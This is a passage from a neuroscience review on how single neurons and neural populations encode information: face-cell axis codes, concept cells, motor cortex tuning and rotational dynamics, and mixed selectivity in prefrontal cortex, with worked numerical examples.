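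The main alternative is the exemplar model, in which a cell has one preferred face and responds less the further a face is from it in any direction. The two models can predict the same responses along the preferred axis, so Chang and Tsao measured responses at right angles to it. The exemplar model predicts a hump there and the axis model predicts a flat line, and the measured responses were nearly flat. They then tested this more directly by working out a cell's axis while still recording from it and generating faces for that cell. Across 22 cells, changing a face at right angles to the axis had 8.5% as much effect as changing it along the axis, even though the faces looked very different.

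The axis model also predicted responses to new faces better, explaining 57% of the variance in 32 cells, compared with 42% for the exemplar model. Noise limited any model to about 71%, so the axis model explained roughly 80% of the explainable variance. That is about twice the best 2005 figure for V1 responses to simulated natural films, but it comes from still pictures of one kind of object, described by features that happened to suit the cells.

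The label "prefers this face" now looks misleading. Suppose the fifty features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an experimenter picks the face, out of 2,000 random ones, that drives an axis cell most. That face will be about 3.4 units from the average face along the cell's axis, but also about 7 units from it in directions that don't affect the response. Only about a fifth of its squared distance from the average (3.4² out of 3.4² + 7²) is related to the response, so someone who studied the picture to explain the response would mostly be studying irrelevant details. The face isn't the strongest possible stimulus either, since one further along the axis would drive the cell harder.

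Some cells in the anterior patch respond to very few faces, from any angle, and had looked like detectors for particular individuals. Chang and Tsao found that these cells also follow the axis model, with a response that rises steeply near the end of the axis. If a cell responded only to faces more than two standard deviations out along its axis, about 46 of the 2,000 random faces would activate it. A test with 25 faces would usually include one such face or none, and if there were one, the cell would seem to be a detector for that person. This would also explain the old puzzle of why the few faces such a cell responds to often don't resemble one another.

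In one of the paper's simulations, a network had to identify each of 200 faces from only ten input units. Axis units did better than exemplar units once the faces varied in more than three dimensions. Colour vision works on the same principle as an axis code, using a few broadly tuned signals instead of a separate detector for every shade.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, disputed the widespread press claim that the study had cracked the code for recognising faces. They noted that physiologists had long proposed that populations of IT cells identify individuals, and they called the idea of one cell for each face a straw man. They are right that population coding was not new, but the exemplar model is more than a straw man. Computer models of object recognition did use units tuned to particular examples, and the cells' flat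 tuning at right angles to the axis is strong evidence against the exemplar model. The experiment does not show whether monkeys recognise individuals by reading these axes, since the animals only had to look.

### A face cell that reverses its preference

Chang and Tsao counted each cell's spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds after the face appeared, and so assumed that the cell's axis stays fixed over that period. Tsao's own group has now shown that the axis changes during it. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face patches in three macaques, using probes that pick up many cells at once, while the animals viewed photographs of real faces and nearly 1,400 pictures of other objects. To describe faces and objects in the same terms, they ran every picture through AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and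 reduced its internal activity to 60 features.

They first averaged over most of the response, as in the earlier work, and fitted two axes to each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from those to faces. The two axes were nearly uncorrelated, although they should match if a face cell measures the same thing in every picture. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the feature space where faces lie, so the cells fired more for more face-like objects. The face axes pointed in many different directions.

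Refitting the axes in 20-millisecond windows showed that the two agreed from about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axis changed across the population, while the object axis did not. The face axis clearly reversed in the two most important dimensions in 62% of cells in the middle patch and 57% in the anterior patch. Faces that had driven a cell strongly now drove it weakly, and vice versa. Cells also became sensitive to finer features.

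A time-averaged tuning curve can hide such a reversal. If a cell's rate rises by 3 spikes per second for each unit of some feature during the first half of the counting window, and falls by 3 during the second half, the average slope is zero and an experimenter would call the cell untuned. More trials would not help, as with the coin-flip neurons, but here the missing information is in the timing of a single cell's spikes.

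Because of this change, a decoder fitted to the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and vice versa. Decoding identified faces better from the early responses when it used few cells, but better from the late responses when it used many. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that face cells first signal that a face is present and then which face it is. This interpretation fits the data well, though they did not test whether the monkeys could still tell faces apart without the late responses.

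A strong response alone doesn't trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with the heads hidden drove the cells harder than some faces did, without changing the axis. The switch came later in the anterior patch than in the middle one, so the anterior patch can't have caused it by sending signals back. The researchers suggest that connections within each patch are responsible, and they built a network model in which cells that inhibit one another produce a reversal. The timing doesn't rule out signals from elsewhere in the brain, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

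Familiarity also alters the late response. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a 2024 study of monkeys, reports that familiar faces evoke weaker responses on average at long latencies. Shi and colleagues cite it as an earlier case of an axis changing partway through a response. The original axis code was measured using only unfamiliar faces.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

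Signals from the human equivalent of IT reach the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming memories. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and patients can volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Christof Koch, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported recordings from eight such patients.

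The researchers first showed each patient about 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. They recorded 993 units (343 single neurons and 650 clusters of neurons they couldn't separate), of which 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, a responsive unit responded to only about 3% of the pictures. The researchers then showed several different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had produced a response. Of the 132 units, 51 responded to varied pictures of the same subject. One in the hippocampus responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name.

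No map of visual features could produce the response to the name. The opinion article *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects other examples, including a later cell that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his name, whether written or spoken by a computer. Physiologists call cells like these concept cells.

Few of these cells responded to only one concept. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Other cells responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa, or to both a spider and a snake. The two members of each pair may be associated in the patient's memory.

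How selective a neuron appears also depends on how many pictures the patient saw. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues used the recordings to estimate that 0.54% of cells respond to a typical item. A rougher calculation from the 2005 figures gives about 0.4%, because about 13% of units were responsive and each of those responded to about 3% of the pictures. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, Waydo's estimate implies that around five million respond to each concept. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 160 of them. An experimenter with 90 pictures would find at most one of these, and could easily mistake it for the only thing the neuron responds to.

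The true number of neurons per concept is probably lower, because the experimenters chose people and places the patients knew well, and electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire. But it can't be anywhere near one. If only one neuron in a billion responded to Aniston, the chance of finding it among 50 recorded units would be about one in 20 million. Even with 90 different pictures, the chance of finding such a cell for any of them would be less than one in 200,000.

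### Similar faces or related people

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, examined what people who activate the same neuron have in common. They showed 12 patients ten photographs each of 50 celebrities and analysed 1,577 neurons. By their criteria, 155 neurons distinguished between people. Only 53 of these responded to a single person, and the other 102 responded to about two and a half people on average. About 79 neurons would pass the first of their two criteria by chance, so although 155 is well above chance, a fair number of them may not be selective.

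Cao and colleagues used a network trained to recognise faces to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the faces of all the people the neuron responded to lay in one region of the map. These neurons seem to respond to a type of face, regardless of whose it is. This differs from the axis code in monkeys, where very different faces can drive a cell equally. Cao and colleagues also looked for axis coding and found no more of it than expected by chance.

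Related people often look alike, which makes it hard to tell whether a neuron is responding to appearance or relatedness. Five of the patients rated pairs of celebrities on both, and the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.40. Among the 62 neurons that the researchers could classify, visual similarity alone explained the responses of 16, relatedness alone explained 6, both contributed for 21, and neither did for 19. The visual neurons began responding 264 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the conceptual ones after 387, and those that responded to one person after 438, which is consistent with a sequence from appearance to concepts.

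A test with faces of people the patient had never seen gives some further support. For 26 neurons, some of these faces fell inside the region that the celebrity photographs had defined, and the neurons fired more for them than for the other strangers' faces. The effect was small, about 0.18 of a standard deviation.

Even so, the 2005 cells aren't detectors of hair and chins. A written name doesn't look like anyone, and Koch reported that the Aniston cell did not respond to other blonde women. But a cell may respond to two people because they look alike rather than because they are associated, so the experimenter has to check for resemblance. Some concept cells also seem to respond more consistently than the face cells of IT. In 2025 Hernan Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that such neurons responded to a person in much the same way across the different stories the patient had learned.

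### Grandmother cells

The phrase "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin, who had recorded from the frog's optic nerve, told his students around 1969. In it, a surgeon removes every neuron that represents a man's mother, then plans to move on to grandmothers. The phrase came to refer to the idea that a dedicated cell represents each person or thing, and most neuroscientists used that idea as an example of how the brain can't work.

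The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the idea of grandmother cells in 2009. His version allowed for many duplicate cells per person, so that losing one would not stop someone from recognizing that person. It also allowed cells to respond weakly to related things, just as a unit that stands for only one word in a computer model of reading is slightly active for words that look similar. Bowers argued that highly selective neurons are what one would expect from such local codes.

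David Plaut and James McClelland replied that real neurons respond to several things, that each thing activates many neurons, and that this overlap helps the brain generalize, for example between chimpanzees and gorillas. Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman also objected, partly because of the sampling arithmetic. They favour a code that is both sparse and distributed. Bowers answered that responses to related things are not evidence against his view, because local networks also produce them.

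The two sides therefore predict much the same recordings. If a cell responds strongly to Aniston and weakly to Kudrow, the weak response is spillover on the local account and part of the representation of Kudrow on the distributed one. Waydo's estimate weakens the local account, because a cell that responds to 50 or more stimuli probably doesn't stand for any one of them. But he inferred that number from averages, and nobody has tested a single cell with thousands of concepts.

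Roy goes further than Bowers and argues that local codes are common throughout the brain. His test is whether a cell has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to other cells. He points out that a unit for a letter responds to every word containing that letter and is still a unit for that letter. By this test he counts orientation-tuned cells in V1 as local. But a V1 cell's rate depends on contrast as well as angle, so it can't be interpreted alone. A face cell of the kind Chang and Tsao described has a clear meaning, the position of a face on one axis, but its response does very little to identify the person. The cell is close to a local code for the axis but is part of a distributed code for the person, so whether a code is local depends on what one takes it to represent.

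He also cites a figure of 40% for medial temporal cells with such explicit responses. In the 2005 recordings, 51 units responded this way, which is 39% of the units that responded to anything but only 5% of all units.

Roy's most interesting evidence is a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. In each patient, they found four neurons that each responded to a different picture. They then superimposed two of the pictures on a screen and let the neurons' firing rates control which one became clearer. By concentrating on the target picture, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%). The computer was comparing neurons, and it only had to choose between two pictures that the experimenters had picked because they knew which neuron went with each. The result therefore doesn't support Roy's claim that a computer could tell what the patient was thinking about from one cell. If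 the patient had been free to think of anything, the Aniston cell might have fired because the patient was thinking of Kudrow.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by silencing the cells that respond most to Aniston and testing whether the patient also became worse at recognising Kudrow, but the electrodes in these patients can't silence chosen cells.

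## Movement direction and population dynamics in motor cortex

A face cell responds to an image on a screen, but a cell in the primary motor cortex (M1) fires before the monkey moves, so the experimenter has to compare its activity with the movement that follows. M1 is a strip of cortex that sends many fibres to the spinal cord, and damage to it can leave the arm almost completely paralysed. In the 1960s Edward Evarts recorded from single M1 cells while awake monkeys pushed and pulled a handle. Many cells fired more for one of the two directions, and their rates also depended on how hard the monkey pushed, but two directions are too few to measure a tuning curve.

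### Reaching in eight directions

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, tested movements in eight directions. The monkey held a handle over a light at the centre of a gently sloping board. After one to three seconds, a second light came on 8 centimetres away in one of the eight directions, and the monkey moved the handle there for a drink. The experimenters recorded one cell at a time and measured its firing rate from the appearance of the second light to the end of the movement.

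Most of the cells that were active in the task fired fastest for one direction and gradually less for directions further from it. The simplest description is a cosine:

$$r = b + m\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$$

Here θ is the direction of the movement, θᵢ is the cell's preferred direction, *b* is its average rate over all directions, and *m* is how far the rate rises above that average at the preferred direction. One cell in the paper had *b* = 32.4 spikes per second, *m* = 22.5 and a preferred direction of 161°. It fired at about 55 spikes per second for reaches in that direction and 10 for reaches in the opposite one. Because the curve is symmetrical, a reach 45° to either side of the preferred direction, at 116° or 206°, would produce the same rate of about 48.

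Expanding the cosine gives a constant plus a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, the two coordinates of the movement's direction. A cosine-tuned cell therefore follows the same rule as a face cell with a preferred axis, but for two features instead of fifty.

The cosine formula describes only about 30% of the 606 cells that Georgopoulos and colleagues found to be related to arm movements. Of the 606, 283 were inactive in this task and fired only for other movements, such as pulling the arm back. Among the other 323 cells, 241 had a preferred direction, and a cosine fitted about three quarters of those reasonably well. Only one cell fired for just one of the eight directions, so the researchers concluded that many cells must together determine the direction of a reach.

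### The population vector

Georgopoulos's group then proposed a way to read the direction from many cells. Draw an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, make it as long as the change in the cell's rate from *b*, and flip it if the rate has fallen. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

$$\mathbf{P} = \sum_i (r_i - b_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i$$

where **c**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the cell's preferred direction. Take four invented neurons with *b* = 20 and *m* = 10, and a movement at 30°, where 0° is to the right and 90° is straight ahead.

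| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from *b* | Rightward part | Forward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Sum | | | 17.3 | 10.0 |

An arrow 17.3 to the right and 10 forward points at 30°, which is correct. If noise lowers the first neuron's rate by 5 spikes per second, the arrow points at 39°. With hundreds of neurons, one neuron's error matters much less, as long as the neurons don't share the same noise.

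The method also needs preferred directions that are evenly spread. If the four neurons preferred 0°, 45°, 45° and 90°, a movement at 0° would give a population vector at 27°, even without noise. The neurons' firing rates would still carry the correct direction, and a linear decoder with fitted weights would recover it. MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe how researchers have used this kind of decoder to let a paralysed patient control a robotic arm in ten dimensions.

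In 1986 Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner tested the population vector on reaches in three dimensions. The vector computed from 224 cells in one monkey missed the direction of movement by 15.8° on average, and the error rose to about 30° with only 12 cells. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) extended the analysis to 475 cells. The group also computed the vector every 20 milliseconds in a two-dimensional task and found that it pointed towards the target before the arm moved. While the monkey was made to wait before moving, the vector pointed in the direction of the coming movement.

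### Direction, force or muscles

Successful decoding shows that the cells' activity depends on movement direction or on something that varies with it. In the reaching task, a monkey that moves its hand to the left also pushes left, accelerates left and contracts the muscles that pull left. Suppose each cell's rate depends only on how hard a certain muscle has to pull. At the start of a reach, the force points along the movement, so each cell's rate is a cosine function of movement direction, and the direction can be decoded from the population vector even though every cell's rate depends only on muscle force. Georgopoulos and colleagues said in 1982 that their task partly confounded the direction of force with the direction of movement.

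Later experiments found that the firing of motor cortex cells was related to nearly every variable physiologists measured. Kalaska, Cohen and colleagues (1989), in *A comparison of movement direction-related versus load direction-related activity*, reported that many direction-tuned cells also changed their firing in a graded way when the monkey resisted loads pulling its arm in different directions. *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* (1999) presents one equation relating a cell's firing rate to the hand's speed and direction. Other laboratories found cells related to position, acceleration, distance to the target and the curvature of the path.

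In 2000 Emanuel Todorov argued that a simple muscle model could explain much of this list. An active muscle pulls less when it is short, and less still while it is shortening. To move the hand as intended, M1 has to compensate for both effects. If M1 cells just activate muscles, then apart from a correction for the geometry of the arm, the population vector should be

$$\mathbf{P}(t-\Delta) \;\propto\; \mathbf{F} + \mu\,\ddot{\mathbf{x}} + \beta\,\dot{\mathbf{x}} + \kappa\,\mathbf{x}$$

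where **F** is the force on outside objects, **x** is the position of the hand, the dots stand for its velocity and acceleration, and Δ is a delay of about a tenth of a second. Todorov used values close to those of a human arm: 1 kilogram for μ, 10 newton-seconds per metre for β and 50 newtons per metre for κ. In a 15-centimetre reach with a top speed of 0.42 metres per second and a top acceleration of 1.85 metres per second squared, the velocity term peaks at 4.2 newtons and the acceleration term at less than 2. An experimenter would therefore find cells that seem to encode velocity, although the model contains nothing but muscle commands.

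He also proposed an explanation for the cosine. In his model, many force generators pull in all directions, each with noise proportional to its activity. The activity around the circle is the sum of a constant, a wave with one cycle, a wave with two cycles, and so on. The constant sets the overall tension, and the one-cycle wave sets the net force. The other waves add noise without changing the net force, so the least noisy pattern is a cosine.

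Todorov then simulated 290 cells, none of which had a separate signal for direction, and sorted them with a procedure that James Ashe and Georgopoulos had used on real cells. The procedure labelled 43% of the simulated cells as related mainly to target direction, compared with the 47% that Ashe and Georgopoulos had reported for M1.

Georgopoulos and Ashe replied that their percentages hardly changed when they left out the square-root transformation of firing rates that Todorov had criticised. Todorov answered that this could not show whether the procedure was biased. Without the transformation, the procedure still labelled 26% of his simulated cells as directional, although none were. Daniel Moran and Schwartz objected that in his model even an inactive muscle acts as a spring, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. Todorov repeated one of his disputed results with a much more detailed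 muscle model and got about the same answer. These exchanges show that direction tuning is weak evidence that cells represent direction, but they don't prove that M1 controls muscles directly. Todorov himself acknowledged that his model could not explain why M1 cells are active during a delay, when the muscles are still.

In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992), Eberhard Fetz had doubted that individual motor cortex cells code movement parameters at all. He pointed out that experimenters tend to select cells whose activity is recognisably related to the task and set the others aside. Fetz had studied M1 cells that connect directly to the motor neurons of the spinal cord, identifiable because muscle activity changes slightly just after each of their spikes. Even these cells often fired in patterns quite unlike the force they helped to produce.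 Artificial networks trained on movement tasks had similar units, which contributed to the output but matched no parameter of it. Fetz still thought single-unit recording was worth doing.

Churchland and Shenoy (2007), in *Temporal Complexity and Heterogeneity of Single-Neuron Activity in Premotor and Motor Cortex*, added evidence for that doubt. They trained monkeys to reach at two instructed speeds, which made repeated reaches similar enough to average the responses without blurring their timing. Many cells' firing rates rose, fell and rose again within one reach. A cell's preferred direction often changed during the movement, or with its speed or distance. Some cells had a pattern that no other recorded cell shared, and hardly any had a pattern like a muscle's. The responses also varied in more ways than they would if every cell depended on a moderate number of movement parameters. A formula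 with enough parameters could fit each cell, but it would explain little if it needed a dozen terms to do so.

### Motor cortex as a dynamical system

Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and their colleagues proposed that motor cortex is better understood as a machine for generating patterns over time. Let **x** be the population's position in the state space. Then

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{u}(t)$$

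where *f* is a rule, set by the connections between neurons, for how the present state leads to the next one, and **u** is input from elsewhere. Preparing a reach puts the population in a certain starting state. The rule then carries it along a path, or trajectory, and the spinal cord turns the activity along the path into muscle contractions. A cell's firing rate is one coordinate of the moving point and need not stand for anything outside the brain.

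A two-neuron example shows how such a system can produce tuned cells. Measure each rate from its baseline, and let the rule be

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -\omega x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \omega x_1$$

The point (*x*₁, *x*₂) then moves around a circle at a constant speed. Suppose that preparing a reach in direction θ puts the point at angle θ on the circle. Neuron 1's rate at time *t* is proportional to cos(θ + ω*t*), so it is cosine-tuned at every moment, but its preferred direction keeps turning. At 2.5 cycles per second, it turns 90° every 100 milliseconds. An experimenter who averages the rate over the first 200 milliseconds will find an ordinary cosine-tuned cell that prefers 270°, but will find no tuning when averaging over 400 milliseconds.

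The same approach may explain why the arm can stay still while M1 prepares a movement. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' rates, one neuron can rise by 5 spikes per second while the other falls by 5, and the muscle's input stays the same. In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues reported that preparatory activity in monkeys lies mostly along directions in the state space where changes in firing rate cancel in this way.

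### Rotations during reaching

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for this kind of circular motion in real recordings. They used 469 neurons from four monkeys, recorded mostly one at a time, and further recordings from electrode arrays implanted in two of the monkeys. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curved around barriers.

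They averaged each cell's response over repetitions of the same reach and subtracted the response common to all the reaches. Next they kept the six directions of the state space in which the population varied most. They then fitted

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = M\mathbf{x}, \qquad M^{\mathsf T} = -M$$

The condition on *M*, called skew-symmetry, allows only rotations. It makes **x**ᵀ*M***x** zero, so the point always moves at right angles to its position and its distance from the centre never changes. The last step of the method, called jPCA, is to plot the data in the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest. A common check, used in *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces*, is to compare the fit of the pure rotation with that of the best unrestricted matrix.

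For about 200 milliseconds around the start of a reach, the population's state rotated in the same direction for nearly every kind of reach. The preparatory activity determined where on the circle the state began and how far it was from the centre. The rotation was surprising because a reach isn't rhythmic. The researchers also found similar rotations where one would expect them, in a walking monkey and in the isolated nervous system of a leech producing its swimming rhythm. They did not find them in the monkeys' muscle activity or in simulated cells tuned to velocity and other movement parameters.

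Most of the 469 neurons came from single-electrode recordings, so earlier researchers could have found the rotations with that older technique. They missed the rotations because they averaged activity over time and described the cells one by one.

The finding has held up in other subjects, but not for every motor area or movement. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* (2015) reports similar rotations in two people with motor neurone disease who moved a cursor with a finger. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) found strong dynamics in motor cortex but largely none in the supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region where single neurons respond in much the same way. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) confirms the rotations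 for reaching but reports weak or no rotations when monkeys shaped their hands to grasp objects. Because M1 controls the hand as well as the arm, rotation can't be a general principle of how M1 works.

### What produces the rotations?

Neurons can trace a loop in state space without influencing each other if they follow the same outside signal with different delays. Suppose neuron 1 fires at 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0 spikes per second in five successive moments, and neuron 2 fires in the same pattern one moment later, at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0. Their joint activity moves from (0, 0) to (10, 0), (10, 10), (0, 10) and back to (0, 0), tracing a square.

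Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues made this objection in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019). Using the 2012 data and simple simulations, they found that jPCA produces rotations whenever neurons peak in a sequence that stays the same across conditions. The simulated responses didn't have to have any other realistic property of motor cortex. They could also draw quite arbitrary curves by fitting weights to the real data.

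In 2016 Jonathan Michaels and colleagues had already shown that simulated velocity-tuned cells with varied delays produce rotations. They then shuffled each neuron's responses separately between kinds of reach, while preserving the overall correlations between neurons. The rotations in the simulated cells survived, but those in motor cortex depended on the original match between neurons and reaches. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham generated random data with the same smoothness over time, correlations between neurons and similarities between conditions as real recordings. The real data showed stronger rotations. The rotations are therefore probably more than a by-product of staggered timing, at least in these data sets.

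Much of the rotation that the 2012 account attributed to *f* in the equation above may instead come from the input, **u**. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) describes artificial networks that control a model arm and receive signals back from it. Their activity rotated even after the researchers removed the connections among each network's units, because the signals from the arm rotated too. Monkeys whose arms were pushed out of place showed rotations in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues reported that mice couldn't reach normally when the experimenters disrupted the input from the thalamus to motor cortex during the movement.

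*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes the rotations to waves of activity that sweep across the population, so that cells peak in sequence. It also lists the areas where researchers have applied jPCA, including primary visual cortex, auditory cortex and prefrontal cortex. Clear rotations in areas that don't drive muscles would make it hard to treat rotations as a signature of movement generation.

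The best recent evidence for the dynamical view comes from a brain-computer interface experiment that doesn't rely on jPCA. In the experiment, which Emily Oby, Aaron Batista and colleagues reported in 2025, activity in a monkey's motor cortex moved a cursor. The researchers first recorded the path that the population's activity naturally took between two states. Then they rewarded the monkeys for producing activity that followed a different path, or the same path backwards. The monkeys could see the cursor and had a strong incentive, but they couldn't do it. If each cell only encoded a parameter of the intended movement, it's hard to see why the reverse order would be impossible. The constraint could still lie partly in the areas that send input to motor cortex, since the experiment tested the whole system.

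### The population doctrine and its critics

Results like these have led some neuroscientists to replace Barlow's neuron doctrine with a population doctrine. In 2019 Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued that in many brain regions the population is the essential unit of computation. They drew on studies of correlated noise, decoding, neural dynamics and artificial networks.

In 2021, Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden organised the population approach around five concepts. The first is the state space, and the second is the manifold, the usually much smaller part of that space that the activity occupies. A coding dimension is a direction in the space along which the population's position varies with something of interest, such as the target of a reach. A subspace is a set of directions that can carry one kind of activity separately from another, as with preparation and movement in M1. The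 fifth concept is dynamics, the rules by which the state changes.

Researchers now use this vocabulary well beyond motor cortex, including for the high-dimensional codes in prefrontal cortex. *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* applies it to human recordings and reports that some patterns appeared only when the researchers analysed many recording sites together.

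In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer argued that explanations of cognition should primarily describe spaces of representations and movement through them, and only secondarily the identities of neurons and the connections between them. They allowed that circuits of particular cells may explain reflexes.

Defenders of single-cell explanations generally accept that populations matter. MacLean and Hatsopoulos compare neurons to digits. The number 12 means something different from a 1 and a 2 side by side, but reading it requires knowing what 1 and 2 mean. They want a theory that includes both tuning and the relations between neurons, partly because synapses connect particular cells, and any account of how the brain produces a pattern of activity has to include those cells and their connections.

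Tuning curves and trajectories are also less opposed than is often claimed. If one knows every cell's average response to every reach at every moment, one can draw all the average trajectories. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) uses this link. It studied monkeys making decisions and inferred from population activity a single hidden decision variable that the experimenters could not have measured from outside. Single cells had very different firing patterns, but much of the variety came from different tuning to that one variable.

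Single cells may also do more than population models include. Barack and Krakauer themselves cite experiments on slices of human cortex in which single neurons detected whether two inputs differed. Reading the coin-flip pair requires the same operation.

The strongest reason to keep track of individual cells in motor cortex is their wiring. Rotating the axes of a state space doesn't change any distance or trajectory, but the axes no longer correspond to cells. Some M1 cells connect directly to motor neurons and others don't connect to the spinal cord at all, so two populations with identical trajectories could move the arm differently. MacLean and Hatsopoulos point to recordings in which pairs of directly connected cells fired in closer synchrony if they drove similar muscles. This synchrony occurs on a scale of milliseconds, so the smoothing that usually precedes jPCA removes it.

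## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Motor cortex is close to the muscles, but the prefrontal cortex (PFC), at the front of the brain, is many connections away from both the muscles and the eyes. People with damage there can usually see and move normally, but they may have trouble following a rule, switching to a new one or ignoring distractions. An experimenter recording from a prefrontal cell has to guess which part of the task the cell is related to, and often there are several.

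### Cells that fit several labels

In the early 1970s, physiologists recorded from prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember something for a few seconds before acting on it. Some cells kept firing throughout the wait, so they looked like memory cells. Later experiments found cells related to rules, categories, expected rewards and numbers, but the labels tended to depend on what the monkeys had been trained to do. In much the same part of the cortex, researchers found category cells in monkeys that had learned to sort pictures and number cells in those that had learned to compare numbers.

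Many cells also fitted more than one label. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a 2024 study of monkeys judging whether two numbers were the same, found some prefrontal cells selective for just the number, its place in the order or the decision, and others selective for combinations of these. Stefano Fusi, a theorist at Columbia University, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that neuroscientists spent decades discarding neurons whose responses they couldn't understand. Fetz had made much the same complaint about motor cortex.

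A cell whose response depends on several task variables has mixed selectivity. (A unit of this sort in an artificial network is usually called polysemantic if the things it responds to seem unrelated.) The mixing can be linear or nonlinear. Take two task variables, *a* and *b*, that are each either +1 or −1. There are four conditions, and one can write any cell's average responses to them exactly as

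$$r = c_0 + c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3\,ab$$

In a cell with pure selectivity, only *c*₁ or only *c*₂ is nonzero. If both are nonzero and *c*₃ is zero, the mixing is linear, and changing *a* has the same effect whatever *b* is. If *c*₃ is nonzero, the mixing is nonlinear, and the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*.

### Two mixed neurons that are as good as two pure ones

Suppose a monkey looks at coloured moving dots, with *a* = +1 for rightward motion and *b* = +1 for red. Two hypothetical neurons have responses of (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 relative to their baseline firing rates.

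| Dots | *a* | *b* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, rightward | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Green, rightward | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Red, leftward | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Green, leftward | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

An experimenter would probably call neuron 1 a detector of red rightward dots and might give up on labeling neuron 2. But a linear decoder recovers both variables exactly, because the sum and difference of the two responses, each divided by √2, are *a* and *b*. This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as variables.

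In the state space, two pure neurons with responses *a* and *b* would place the four conditions at the corners of a square. The mixed pair rotates the square by 45° and flips it, which leaves every distance unchanged. Red rightward dots are still 2 units from green rightward ones and 2.83 from green leftward ones.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, work out the general relationship. If **f**(*s*) is the population's average response to stimulus *s*, its geometry is the full set of distances

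$$d(s_i, s_j) = \lVert \mathbf{f}(s_i) - \mathbf{f}(s_j) \rVert$$

The tuning curves give every **f**(*s*), so they determine the geometry. For example, if neurons have narrow orientation tuning, two bars 30° apart may activate entirely different cells, so the responses to them are as far apart in the state space as those to bars 90° apart. With wide tuning, bars 30° apart activate many of the same cells, and the responses lie much closer together.

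The geometry does not determine the tuning curves. Rotating the whole set of points preserves every distance but replaces each neuron's tuning curve with a weighted sum of the original curves. Kriegeskorte and Wei rotate a population with bell-shaped orientation curves and get a population with qualitatively different curves but the same geometry. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and doesn't depend on the stimulus, the two populations are equally good for telling any pair of stimuli apart. Labelling the cells one by one would give two very different descriptions of the same available information.

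Real noise is often not uniform, since a neuron's variance tends to rise with its firing rate. Rescaling the responses can often make the noise roughly uniform, but Kriegeskorte and Wei regard noise that varies with the stimulus as an unresolved problem in general. The geometry also doesn't show which neurons carry the information, so predicting the effect of a lesion requires knowing their tuning. Destroying the pure neuron that encodes *a* removes the information about motion but leaves colour intact. If neuron 2 of the mixed pair is destroyed instead, neuron 1's response still identifies red rightward and green leftward dots but is the same for the other two kinds.

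### What a third neuron adds

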